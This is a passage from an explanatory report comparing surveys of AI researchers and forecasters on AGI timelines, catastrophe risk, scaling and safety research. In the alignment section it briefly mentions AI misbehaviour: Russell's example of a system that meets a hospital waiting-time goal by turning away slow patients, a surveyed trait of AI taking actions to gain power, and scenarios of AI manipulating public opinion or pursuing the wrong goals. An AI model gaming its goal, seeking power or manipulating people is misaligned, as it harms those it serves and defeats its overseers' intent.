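The tournament's shorter-term questions haven't settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Even if the experts had been clearly more accurate, that would have been only a weak reason to prefer their 3%, because the questions covered several subjects and at most three years.

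Both groups underestimated AI progress. That might be a reason to raise both estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The surveys are meant to be monthly, but the ninth did not close until June 2026. Each survey has five or six questions and asks members to explain their answers. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the median ESPAI respondent. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

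*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the following numbers for the first three waves.

| Group | Members | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, including authors of well-cited work on AI and technology |
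| AI policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at prominent policy institutions |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them |
| Public | 1,400 | Mostly committed participants in the institute's earlier studies |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others. It wanted experts policymakers would likely consult. This approach includes economists and policy specialists, whom the ESPAI mostly misses, but gives the organisers more influence over who counts as an expert.

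Non-response is a problem for this panel too. The institute's lists for the four expert groups contained 4,013 names, and only 280 of them, or 7%, completed a survey. Referrals and other additions presumably account for the rest of the 339 experts. But the institute could check for one kind of bias that AI Impacts could not. It looked for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and counted anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. On this broad definition, 14% of invitees had ties, compared with 28% of respondents. People with ties were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them.

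The institute corrected for this by giving these respondents' answers less weight, and the overall results hardly changed. That is reassuring for the first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and adoption, but less so for questions about catastrophe, where their views may differ more from other people's.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, while the public usually expected slower progress. The four kinds of experts did not differ systematically, whereas in the interviews by Field and colleagues, frontier-company staff saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. A modest difference between frontier staff and everyone else could easily fail to show up in the panel, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

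Because members give ranges as well as central forecasts, the institute can separate personal uncertainty from disagreement between members. The variance of the combined forecast equals the average variance within each member's forecast plus the variance between members' average forecasts. Across the questions that allowed this calculation, personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement for 51%, so about half the variance would remain even if all members agreed on a central forecast.

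### The 2026 forecasts of AGI and catastrophe

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

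These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

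The institute's definition of AGI differs from the ESPAI's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in several ways:

| | AGI in LEAP | HLMI in the ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task, physical or not |
| Human standard | A professional at the 90th percentile, based on 2025 performance | Human workers |
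| Cost | Up to five times the cost of human labour | Less than human workers |
| Availability | Commercially available | Feasible |
| Condition | Most panelists agree that AGI exists before 2100 | Science continues without major disruption |

A footnote in the institute's announcement gives another definition, under which a commercial system must outperform the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

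The panel's date of 2050 and the latest ESPAI date of 2042 are for different milestones, so the panel isn't necessarily eight years more cautious. The panel's AGI is easier to achieve in some ways, because it excludes physical work and can cost more than people do, but harder in others, because it must beat top professionals and be on sale. Nobody has measured how much each difference moves the date. The effect could be large, given how far apart the forecasts for automating tasks and occupations are.

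In the next wave, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The median estimates for 2050 were 1% and 5%.

These conditional forecasts indicate how much the danger depends on the speed of progress, which a single overall probability can't do. They don't prove that slowing AI down would reduce the risk fivefold, since a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways. They also measure something different from the ESPAI's extinction questions, since a catastrophe could kill a billion people and still leave humanity in control.

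### The metaprediction dispute

The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute wanted to score the forecasts, but people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true. It therefore asked members for a metaprediction, a forecast of what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

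The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the white paper first reported as the probability that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose each scenario.

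Suppose a member thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is her best answer because the institute penalised squared errors. If it had penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Someone who expected the same voting patterns but answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

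Few people are likely to do this calculation during a survey, especially when the question is three and a half pages long. Many probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress. According to titotal, one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the question, arguing that a member who will always call progress rapid can still usefully predict what his peers will say. But titotal replied that two people could both answer 50% for different reasons. One might think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it if it happens, while the other might think the panel votes at random. Asking members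 for their own probability as well as a prediction about the panel would distinguish these two views.

Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but notes that few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, since it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Presenting this scenario as slow may have encouraged members to expect faster progress.

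The AGI question is also a metaprediction, though it is correctly phrased as the probability of a majority view rather than the size of a vote. The 80% is therefore the chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists, and a panelist's own probability that AGI will exist could be higher or lower. The heading of the institute's announcement omits this distinction and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

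Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly complains that the summary of an earlier wave left out nuance found in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in that dispute, because the question was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

### What the resolved questions show so far

Early evidence suggests that AI is improving faster on standard tests, or benchmarks, than the panel expects. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

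That score came from a small test. As a reader commented, there were only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four previous leaders had solved three between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six. So the forecast for 2026 was too low, but saying that progress was five years ahead of expectations would be an exaggeration.

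Another forecast looks low. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

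Together with the tournament's results, this is fairly good evidence that experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for AGI. A panel member may expect slow progress towards AGI because she thinks high test scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace a professional, so surprisingly high scores needn't change her forecast much.

### The AI Futures Project's open survey

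The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, and AI Digest, a website about AI progress, run a yearly survey that anyone can enter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the forecasts for 2025 in a joint post with both groups. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less.

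Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%, whereas only 38% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 put it at 10% or more. Self-selection probably explains much of this difference, since people who follow a site about rapid AI progress are likely to expect it. Epoch AI gives the ESPAI's definition of HLMI for this survey, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits it to cognitive tasks.

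| Forecast for 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
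| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, though two were much too low and one was too high. Some were easier than they look, because about two-thirds of respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth rates many of them used would have given at most about $19 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening.

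The AI Futures Project suggests that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it sooner, so the 2025 results give no reason to prefer the earlier date.

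## What language researchers believe, and what they think their colleagues believe

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own opinions and for guesses at how many of their colleagues shared them. Most surveys of AI researchers collect only the respondents' own opinions. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it shows what the field thought shortly before its subject became widely known.

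### Two questions about every statement

The survey contained 32 statements, and respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to pick a side. Respondents could still say that a question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer. The published percentages exclude these answers, which made up less than 20% of responses to each statement.

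After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of the field would agree, fully or weakly, by choosing one of five equal ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. They gave their own views separately, which avoided a problem with the metapredictions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where respondents' own views had to be inferred from their predictions.

The idea came from David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers who had surveyed their own profession. They suspected that a field's received wisdom may rest on what most people think most people think. Michael and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because a junior researcher may avoid a topic she wrongly believes reviewers will dismiss, and others may spend pages defending a view that most of their readers already hold.

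The team defined "the field" as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years, and counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who met this definition, about 5% of the field.

Not everyone who qualified was contacted, so the 5% isn't a response rate in the usual sense. The team advertised on Twitter, on a professional mailing list, in laboratories' chat channels, and with posters and stickers at a conference in Dublin. It also sent personal e-mails to 568 prolific authors. Twitter brought in 37% of respondents. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), while residents of the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. About three-quarters of respondents worked or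 studied at universities.

### A worked example: scaling

One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

To calculate the predicted share, the team counts each prediction as the midpoint of its range. For example, suppose 20 respondents make the predictions below.

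| Predicted share who agree | Counted as | Respondents (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 3 | 30 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 5 | 150 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 5 | 250 |
| 60–80% | 70% | 6 | 420 |
| 80–100% | 90% | 1 | 90 |
| Total | – | 20 | 940 |

Dividing 940 by 20 gives 47%, which is also the average prediction in the real survey. In fact 17% agreed, and the gap of 30 percentage points was the largest in the survey.

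Using the midpoint of each range can't have created the overestimate. Even if every respondent had meant the lowest number in the range they chose, the average prediction would have been 37%, more than twice the true figure.

The shortage of industry researchers probably doesn't explain it either, although companies are closely associated with scaling. About 22% of respondents worked in industry. Even if all the statement's supporters were in that group, about 77% of industry respondents would have agreed, and a field split evenly between companies and universities would have reached only 39%, still below the predicted 47%. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because the other 95% of the field may hold different views. The prediction would have been right if nearly half of them agreed with the statement, almost three times the rate among respondents.

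Some respondents may also have taken the statement literally when giving their own view and loosely when predicting other people's. "Practically any important problem" is a very strong claim, and someone who rejected it might still have thought that many colleagues favored scaling and predicted that share instead. Michael and colleagues argue that unclear wording should affect both questions equally, but it doesn't have to. The gap was in the same direction but about half the size for a milder statement, that the field focuses too much on scale. Respondents predicted that 58% would agree, and 72% did. So the field does seem to have overestimated support for scaling, though perhaps by less than 30 points.

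### False beliefs and plain ignorance

The next table compares actual and predicted agreement for some of the other statements, using figures from the conference version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023).

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| A model also trained on images or other data could do so | 67% | 60% |
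| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Some problems will require assumptions that experts build in | 51% | 37% |
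| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

An average prediction near 50% is hard to interpret, because people who have no idea tend to choose the middle range. The 47% for scaling might therefore mean that researchers didn't know how unpopular the claim was, rather than that they thought it was popular. The same goes for the 53% in the last row. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility, and their figures on individual errors suggest that it matters a lot. When they grouped respondents by confidence in their predictions, even the most accurate group was off by 18.5 points on average. Someone who chose the middle range for all 32 statements would have been off by only about 17.

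Confidence was no guide to accuracy. The few respondents who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points.

The average predictions contain more information than most individual guesses because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they still missed the true figures by about 12 points. For some statements, they were also too low in a way that ignorance can't explain. About half of respondents thought that some important problems would require experts to build in assumptions, such as rules about how language works, instead of leaving a model to learn everything from data. If people had been guessing, the average prediction should have been close to 50%, which was about the right answer, but it was 37%. A similar statement about representations of language based on linguistic theory got 50% agreement and an average prediction of 38%. These two results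 are better evidence that researchers misjudged their colleagues' views than the result for the scaling statement, although the gaps are less than half as large.

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion, including on social media, gives too much weight to some voices. In 2022 much of that discussion concerned a few very large models from a few companies. Researchers who followed it could easily have concluded that their doubts about scaling were unusual, and if they kept quiet as a result, that impression would have become stronger. The survey can't test this explanation because it didn't measure what people read or said in public.

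### Language understanding and AGI

When asked whether language models could understand language, 51% of respondents agreed, and the average prediction was that 49% would. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew the question was controversial. That is fair for the field as a whole, but individual respondents may not have known it, because the average would also be near 50% if half of them expected almost everyone to agree and the other half expected almost nobody to.

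The even split also depends on who took part. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Men agreed more often than women, by 58% to 37%. Weighting the responses to match the regional makeup of the ACL's membership would put overall agreement at about 46%. Michael and colleagues chose not to make adjustments like this, partly because the few Asian researchers who responded may not be typical of the many who didn't.

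The survey did not define "understand" or "AGI" but told respondents to use the meanings they thought the community should adopt. This avoided an argument over definitions, but two people who agreed that recent models were steps towards AGI may have meant quite different things by the term.

Of the respondents who considered AGI a priority, 74% also thought that recent progress led towards it, compared with 37% of the rest. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, lists the 58% who called AGI a priority under the claim that NLP is on a path to AGI, but about a quarter of them didn't agree that recent models were significant steps towards it. Someone can reasonably want research on a technology's risks without thinking that current work will produce it.

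The results on AGI and scaling are also compatible, since someone can think large models are a significant step towards AGI and that further steps will require new ideas. At least 40% of respondents held roughly this combination of views, because 57% saw progress towards AGI and only 17% thought existing techniques would be enough even for NLP.

### Why "plausible" is not a probability

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could, this century, cause a disaster at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They did not estimate how likely such a disaster was, so the 36% should not be read as a probability.

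People interpret "plausible" differently, as they do "very unlikely", so the answers don't show whether respondents disagreed about AI or about the word. If everyone who agreed had meant 1% and everyone else 0%, the mean probability would have been 0.36%. If those who agreed had meant 30% and the rest 5%, it would have been 14%. Both are consistent with the survey result, so the result can't be converted into a figure comparable to the ESPAI's extinction estimates.

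Among respondents who expected future NLP research to be good for the world on balance, 32% still thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect it to be good. Michael and colleagues infer that many respondents either didn't take "plausible" to mean likely or thought the possible benefits outweighed the danger.

The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war, so the 36% leaves out people who were seriously worried about lesser harms. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. A researcher with that objection might have disagreed with the statement but still feared the kind of disaster it described.

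As with the statements in Field's survey of worldviews, though, respondents didn't have to come up with a percentage for this one. The 36% is therefore useful evidence that concern about catastrophe was fairly common among language researchers before ChatGPT. The average prediction of 37% suggests that this would not have surprised the field.

### Scaling after ChatGPT

By the time the conference version appeared in July 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and some researchers had described it as a step towards AGI. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may have changed. They add that training on more data had brought further gains, but that the best models also used new techniques. This makes the scaling statement hard to judge in hindsight, because it concerned techniques that were established in 2022. The success of later models shows that the 17% were right only if those models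 relied little on newer techniques.

Some of the survey's other statements will be easier to check. In 2022, 30% of respondents expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years. 61% thought at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would clearly draw on the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) later asked a different question about scaling. It surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, alongside the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers. About 67% of respondents were at universities and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and around a fifth were students. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely"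 or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence.

Brookings reports the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but fewer people may have answered the question. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on, and slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew the same share as reasoning, the 76% would represent about 200 people instead of 361. That would still be a clear majority of those who answered, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may think differently from those who skip them.

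The wording covers more than language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers only to them. "Current AI approaches" is also vague, because in early 2025 a respondent could have counted the new models trained to reason step by step as either a current approach or a departure from one.

The 76% is not comparable with the 83% who rejected the scaling statement in 2022, so the lower figure is not evidence that doubts had eased slightly. The earlier statement was about solving problems in language, and the later one was about general intelligence. The two surveys also drew on different communities and used different answer scales.

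Another AAAI result suggests what the doubters thought was missing. Of those who answered, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would have to rely at least half on symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. This resembles the support in 2022 for linguistic structure and built-in assumptions. The AAAI result may partly reflect the association's membership, since many of its researchers have spent their careers on symbolic methods.

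The AAAI survey doesn't show that most researchers thought AGI was far away. Someone who gives scaling a 20% chance of success would call it unlikely, and an untried method might also succeed. The result is therefore compatible with the 2042 date from the latest ESPAI wave, if researchers expected someone to find the missing ideas within a couple of decades.

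## What researchers want done about safety, regulation and the pace of development

Most AI researchers want more research on AI safety, but they disagree about whether AI should advance faster or slower. Portfolio, citing AI Impacts' report on the 2024 ESPAI wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports that 72% wanted more safety research, while 34% supported faster progress and 34% supported slower progress.

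### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. AI Impacts introduces it by summarising a 2014 argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a very capable system told to reduce the average waiting time in a city's hospitals could do so by turning away the patients who take longest to treat, because the goal didn't require treating them.

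Respondents then say whether the argument identifies an important problem, and how that problem compares with others in AI in difficulty and in the value of working on it today. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. On difficulty, 36% called it harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% called it much harder. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Ratings on all three questions have risen since 2016.

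A researcher can think a problem is important without thinking it especially valuable to work on, because the value of the work also depends on how much progress it would bring. If solving alignment matters twice as much as solving some other problem, but a year of work gets only half as far, the two are equally good uses of the year. Timing also affects the value of the work, since a researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2070 may doubt that methods for controlling today's systems will still apply to it.

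Other answers from 2023 suggest why the problem looked hard. About 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. Without knowing those reasons, it is difficult for people to check whether a system is pursuing the goal they gave it. AI Impacts also asked about eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

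### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts defines safety research as AI research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. It asks how much society should prioritise this research compared with how much it does now. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a similar question from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey.

| Survey | Answers | Wanted safety research to get more priority |
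|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | 68% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| ESPAI 2024 | – | 72% |

The 2016 figure is 49% in Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper and 47% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Either way, the rise between 2016 and 2022 is far too large to be chance. The changes since then are small, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations about timing much more than their views on safety research.

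The 2019 result suggests that most of the increase happened within three years of the first survey, but it could have come somewhat later, because the surveys described AI safety differently. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Few people who build AI would object to those aims, so this description may have attracted more support than the ESPAI's, which focuses on risk.

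According to AI Impacts, a third of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 wanted society to prioritise safety research "much more", more than twice the share in 2016.

These percentages don't show how much more safety research respondents want. One respondent may want a small increase and another a tenfold one. Answers also depend on how much research is already being done. If spending on safety research doubled between two surveys and 70% asked for more each time, the 70% in the second survey would be asking for more than twice the original amount.

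Wanting more safety research is in some tension with not rating work on alignment above other work, since moving a researcher from another problem to alignment makes sense only if alignment is the better use of her time. But the priority question concerns society as a whole, so the extra money needn't come from other AI research. Safety research also covers much more than Russell's problem. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an additional example of safety research, about biases in AI, and their answers were no different from the other half's.

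Many researchers who want more safety research also think that people's concerns about AI come largely from misunderstanding. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 59% the year before. In the same survey, 70% wanted more safety research, so if the people who got each question were typical of the whole sample, at least a quarter of respondents held both views. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher could believe that the public misunderstands AI and still want more work on safety.

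### The scenarios that worry researchers

AI Impacts asks some respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The table shows the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues and the 2024 figures from Portfolio, which gives a range for the third, fourth and fifth scenarios.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
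|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | – |
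| Powerful AI has the wrong goals (two scenarios) | Over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

The two scenarios in the last row are a catastrophe and people losing much of their role in making decisions. Portfolio reports 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe, but its descriptions are too loose to match confidently to the two scenarios.

Most of the top five scenarios involve people using AI to harm others. Researchers can worry about these without believing in an AI with its own goals, and some were already happening in 2023. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme", catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals came seventh, just behind biased AI systems making unjust situations worse.

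The ranking doesn't show which scenarios researchers consider worst. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both. A respondent might choose "substantial" for deepfakes because she thinks they are certain to spread and do moderate harm, and also choose it for a catastrophe that she thinks is unlikely but would end civilisation.

In the 2024 results, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, but fewer than half thought that either scenario about AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial concern. The scenarios' thirty-year limit may explain part of this difference, since most of the extinction questions had no time limit. Some respondents may also have been thinking of extinction through deliberate misuse. But it is hard to see why someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of losing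 humanity's future would choose "a little concern". The mismatch is some evidence that not all of the percentages are considered beliefs.

Researchers' concerns look similar to the public's in some respects. Grace and colleagues cite two American polls from 2023 in which 80% and 85% of people were concerned about misinformation or deepfakes. In one poll 50% of people were concerned about unemployment, and in the other 68%, compared with 47% of researchers. The researchers were asked about a more extreme outcome, in which most people lose all economic power, so they may be no less worried about ordinary job losses.

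### Why only 3% name existential risk first

Researchers appear much less worried about extinction in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Its more than 4,000 respondents described their concerns in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

When a survey asks each person to name one main concern, the shares for all concerns add up to 100%, and a worry that everyone ranks second gets 0%. ESPAI respondents can choose "extreme" for all eleven scenarios, and in 2024 the shares for the top five alone added up to about 370%. The two surveys would therefore give very different percentages even if the same people had answered both.

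Open questions also measure what comes to mind. A researcher who works on medical imaging may think first of biased diagnoses or lost jobs, and mention extinction only when asked about it. A list reminds people of concerns they wouldn't have brought up. The 3% is therefore better evidence of what researchers think about unprompted, while the ESPAI better indicates whether they would dismiss extinction as a serious possibility.

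The Cybernews poll of October 2026 falls between the two approaches. Playtech reports that when respondents chose the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% picked misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% picked structural effects, including economic disruption and the concentration of power, and 20.4% picked misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their designers didn't intend. The misalignment figure is almost seven times the 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, although each person could still pick only one answer. The difference is probably partly because the poll offered misalignment as an option, and partly because misalignment is a broader category than existential risk. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys.

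O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had many more respondents than the 2024 ESPAI but a lower response rate, so neither is clearly more representative. Non-response could have raised the ESPAI's figures, but it can hardly explain the whole contrast with 3%, since the questions were so different.

### Regulation and other remedies

There is much less evidence about the kind of regulation researchers want. The ESPAI question on safety research doesn't cover who should pay for it or whether the law should require it. A respondent who wants "much more" could favour government grants, voluntary spending by companies, or a rule that companies can't release a model until outsiders have tested it.

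The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that researchers who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Most interviewees saw the automation of AI research as a severe and urgent risk, and they most often worried that it would concentrate power and speed up progress in secret. But they proposed different measures, and some explained why a measure might be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. Policies that reduce secrecy can also concentrate power. A government could make advanced AI research easier to supervise by limiting it to a few licensed laboratories, but this would also give those laboratories more power.

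Some company insiders call for regulation. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on video, according to smartmania.cz. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews are useful for their arguments but can't show how common those arguments are.

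Researchers can expect AI to be beneficial and still want precautions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents were optimistic about HLMI and 70% wanted more safety research. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 38% of respondents held both views, which is more than half of the optimists.

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. Given this gap, a government shouldn't assume that AI experts speak for the public on how much risk is acceptable. But the gap doesn't show that experts want less regulation than the public does. An expert might expect AI to do a lot of good because she expects governments to regulate it well.

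### Faster or slower

In 2023, AI Impacts began asking respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post on that year's results, gives the 675 answers to one decimal place.

| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
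|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The "somewhat slower" figure is the 34% who wanted slower progress minus the 9% who wanted it much slower. Portfolio's figures add up to 97%, which is a little too low for rounding to explain.

The total share who preferred slower progress hardly changed between the two years, but more of those respondents chose "much slower". If AI Impacts again showed the question to about a quarter of respondents, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in a hundred. The fall in support for faster progress is less certain, since chance would produce one that size about one time in seven. The lower response rate in 2024 could also have contributed to both changes.

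Even in 2024, about 63% of researchers preferred the current speed of AI development or something faster. In 2023, 15.6% chose "much faster", more than three times the share who chose "much slower".

Respondents who prefer faster progress don't necessarily think the risk of catastrophe is small. Some may expect AI to cure diseases or help with other dangers, and think the lives saved outweigh the added risk. Others may think slower progress wouldn't make AI safer unless somebody used the extra time well. Answers to the question reflect all of these considerations.

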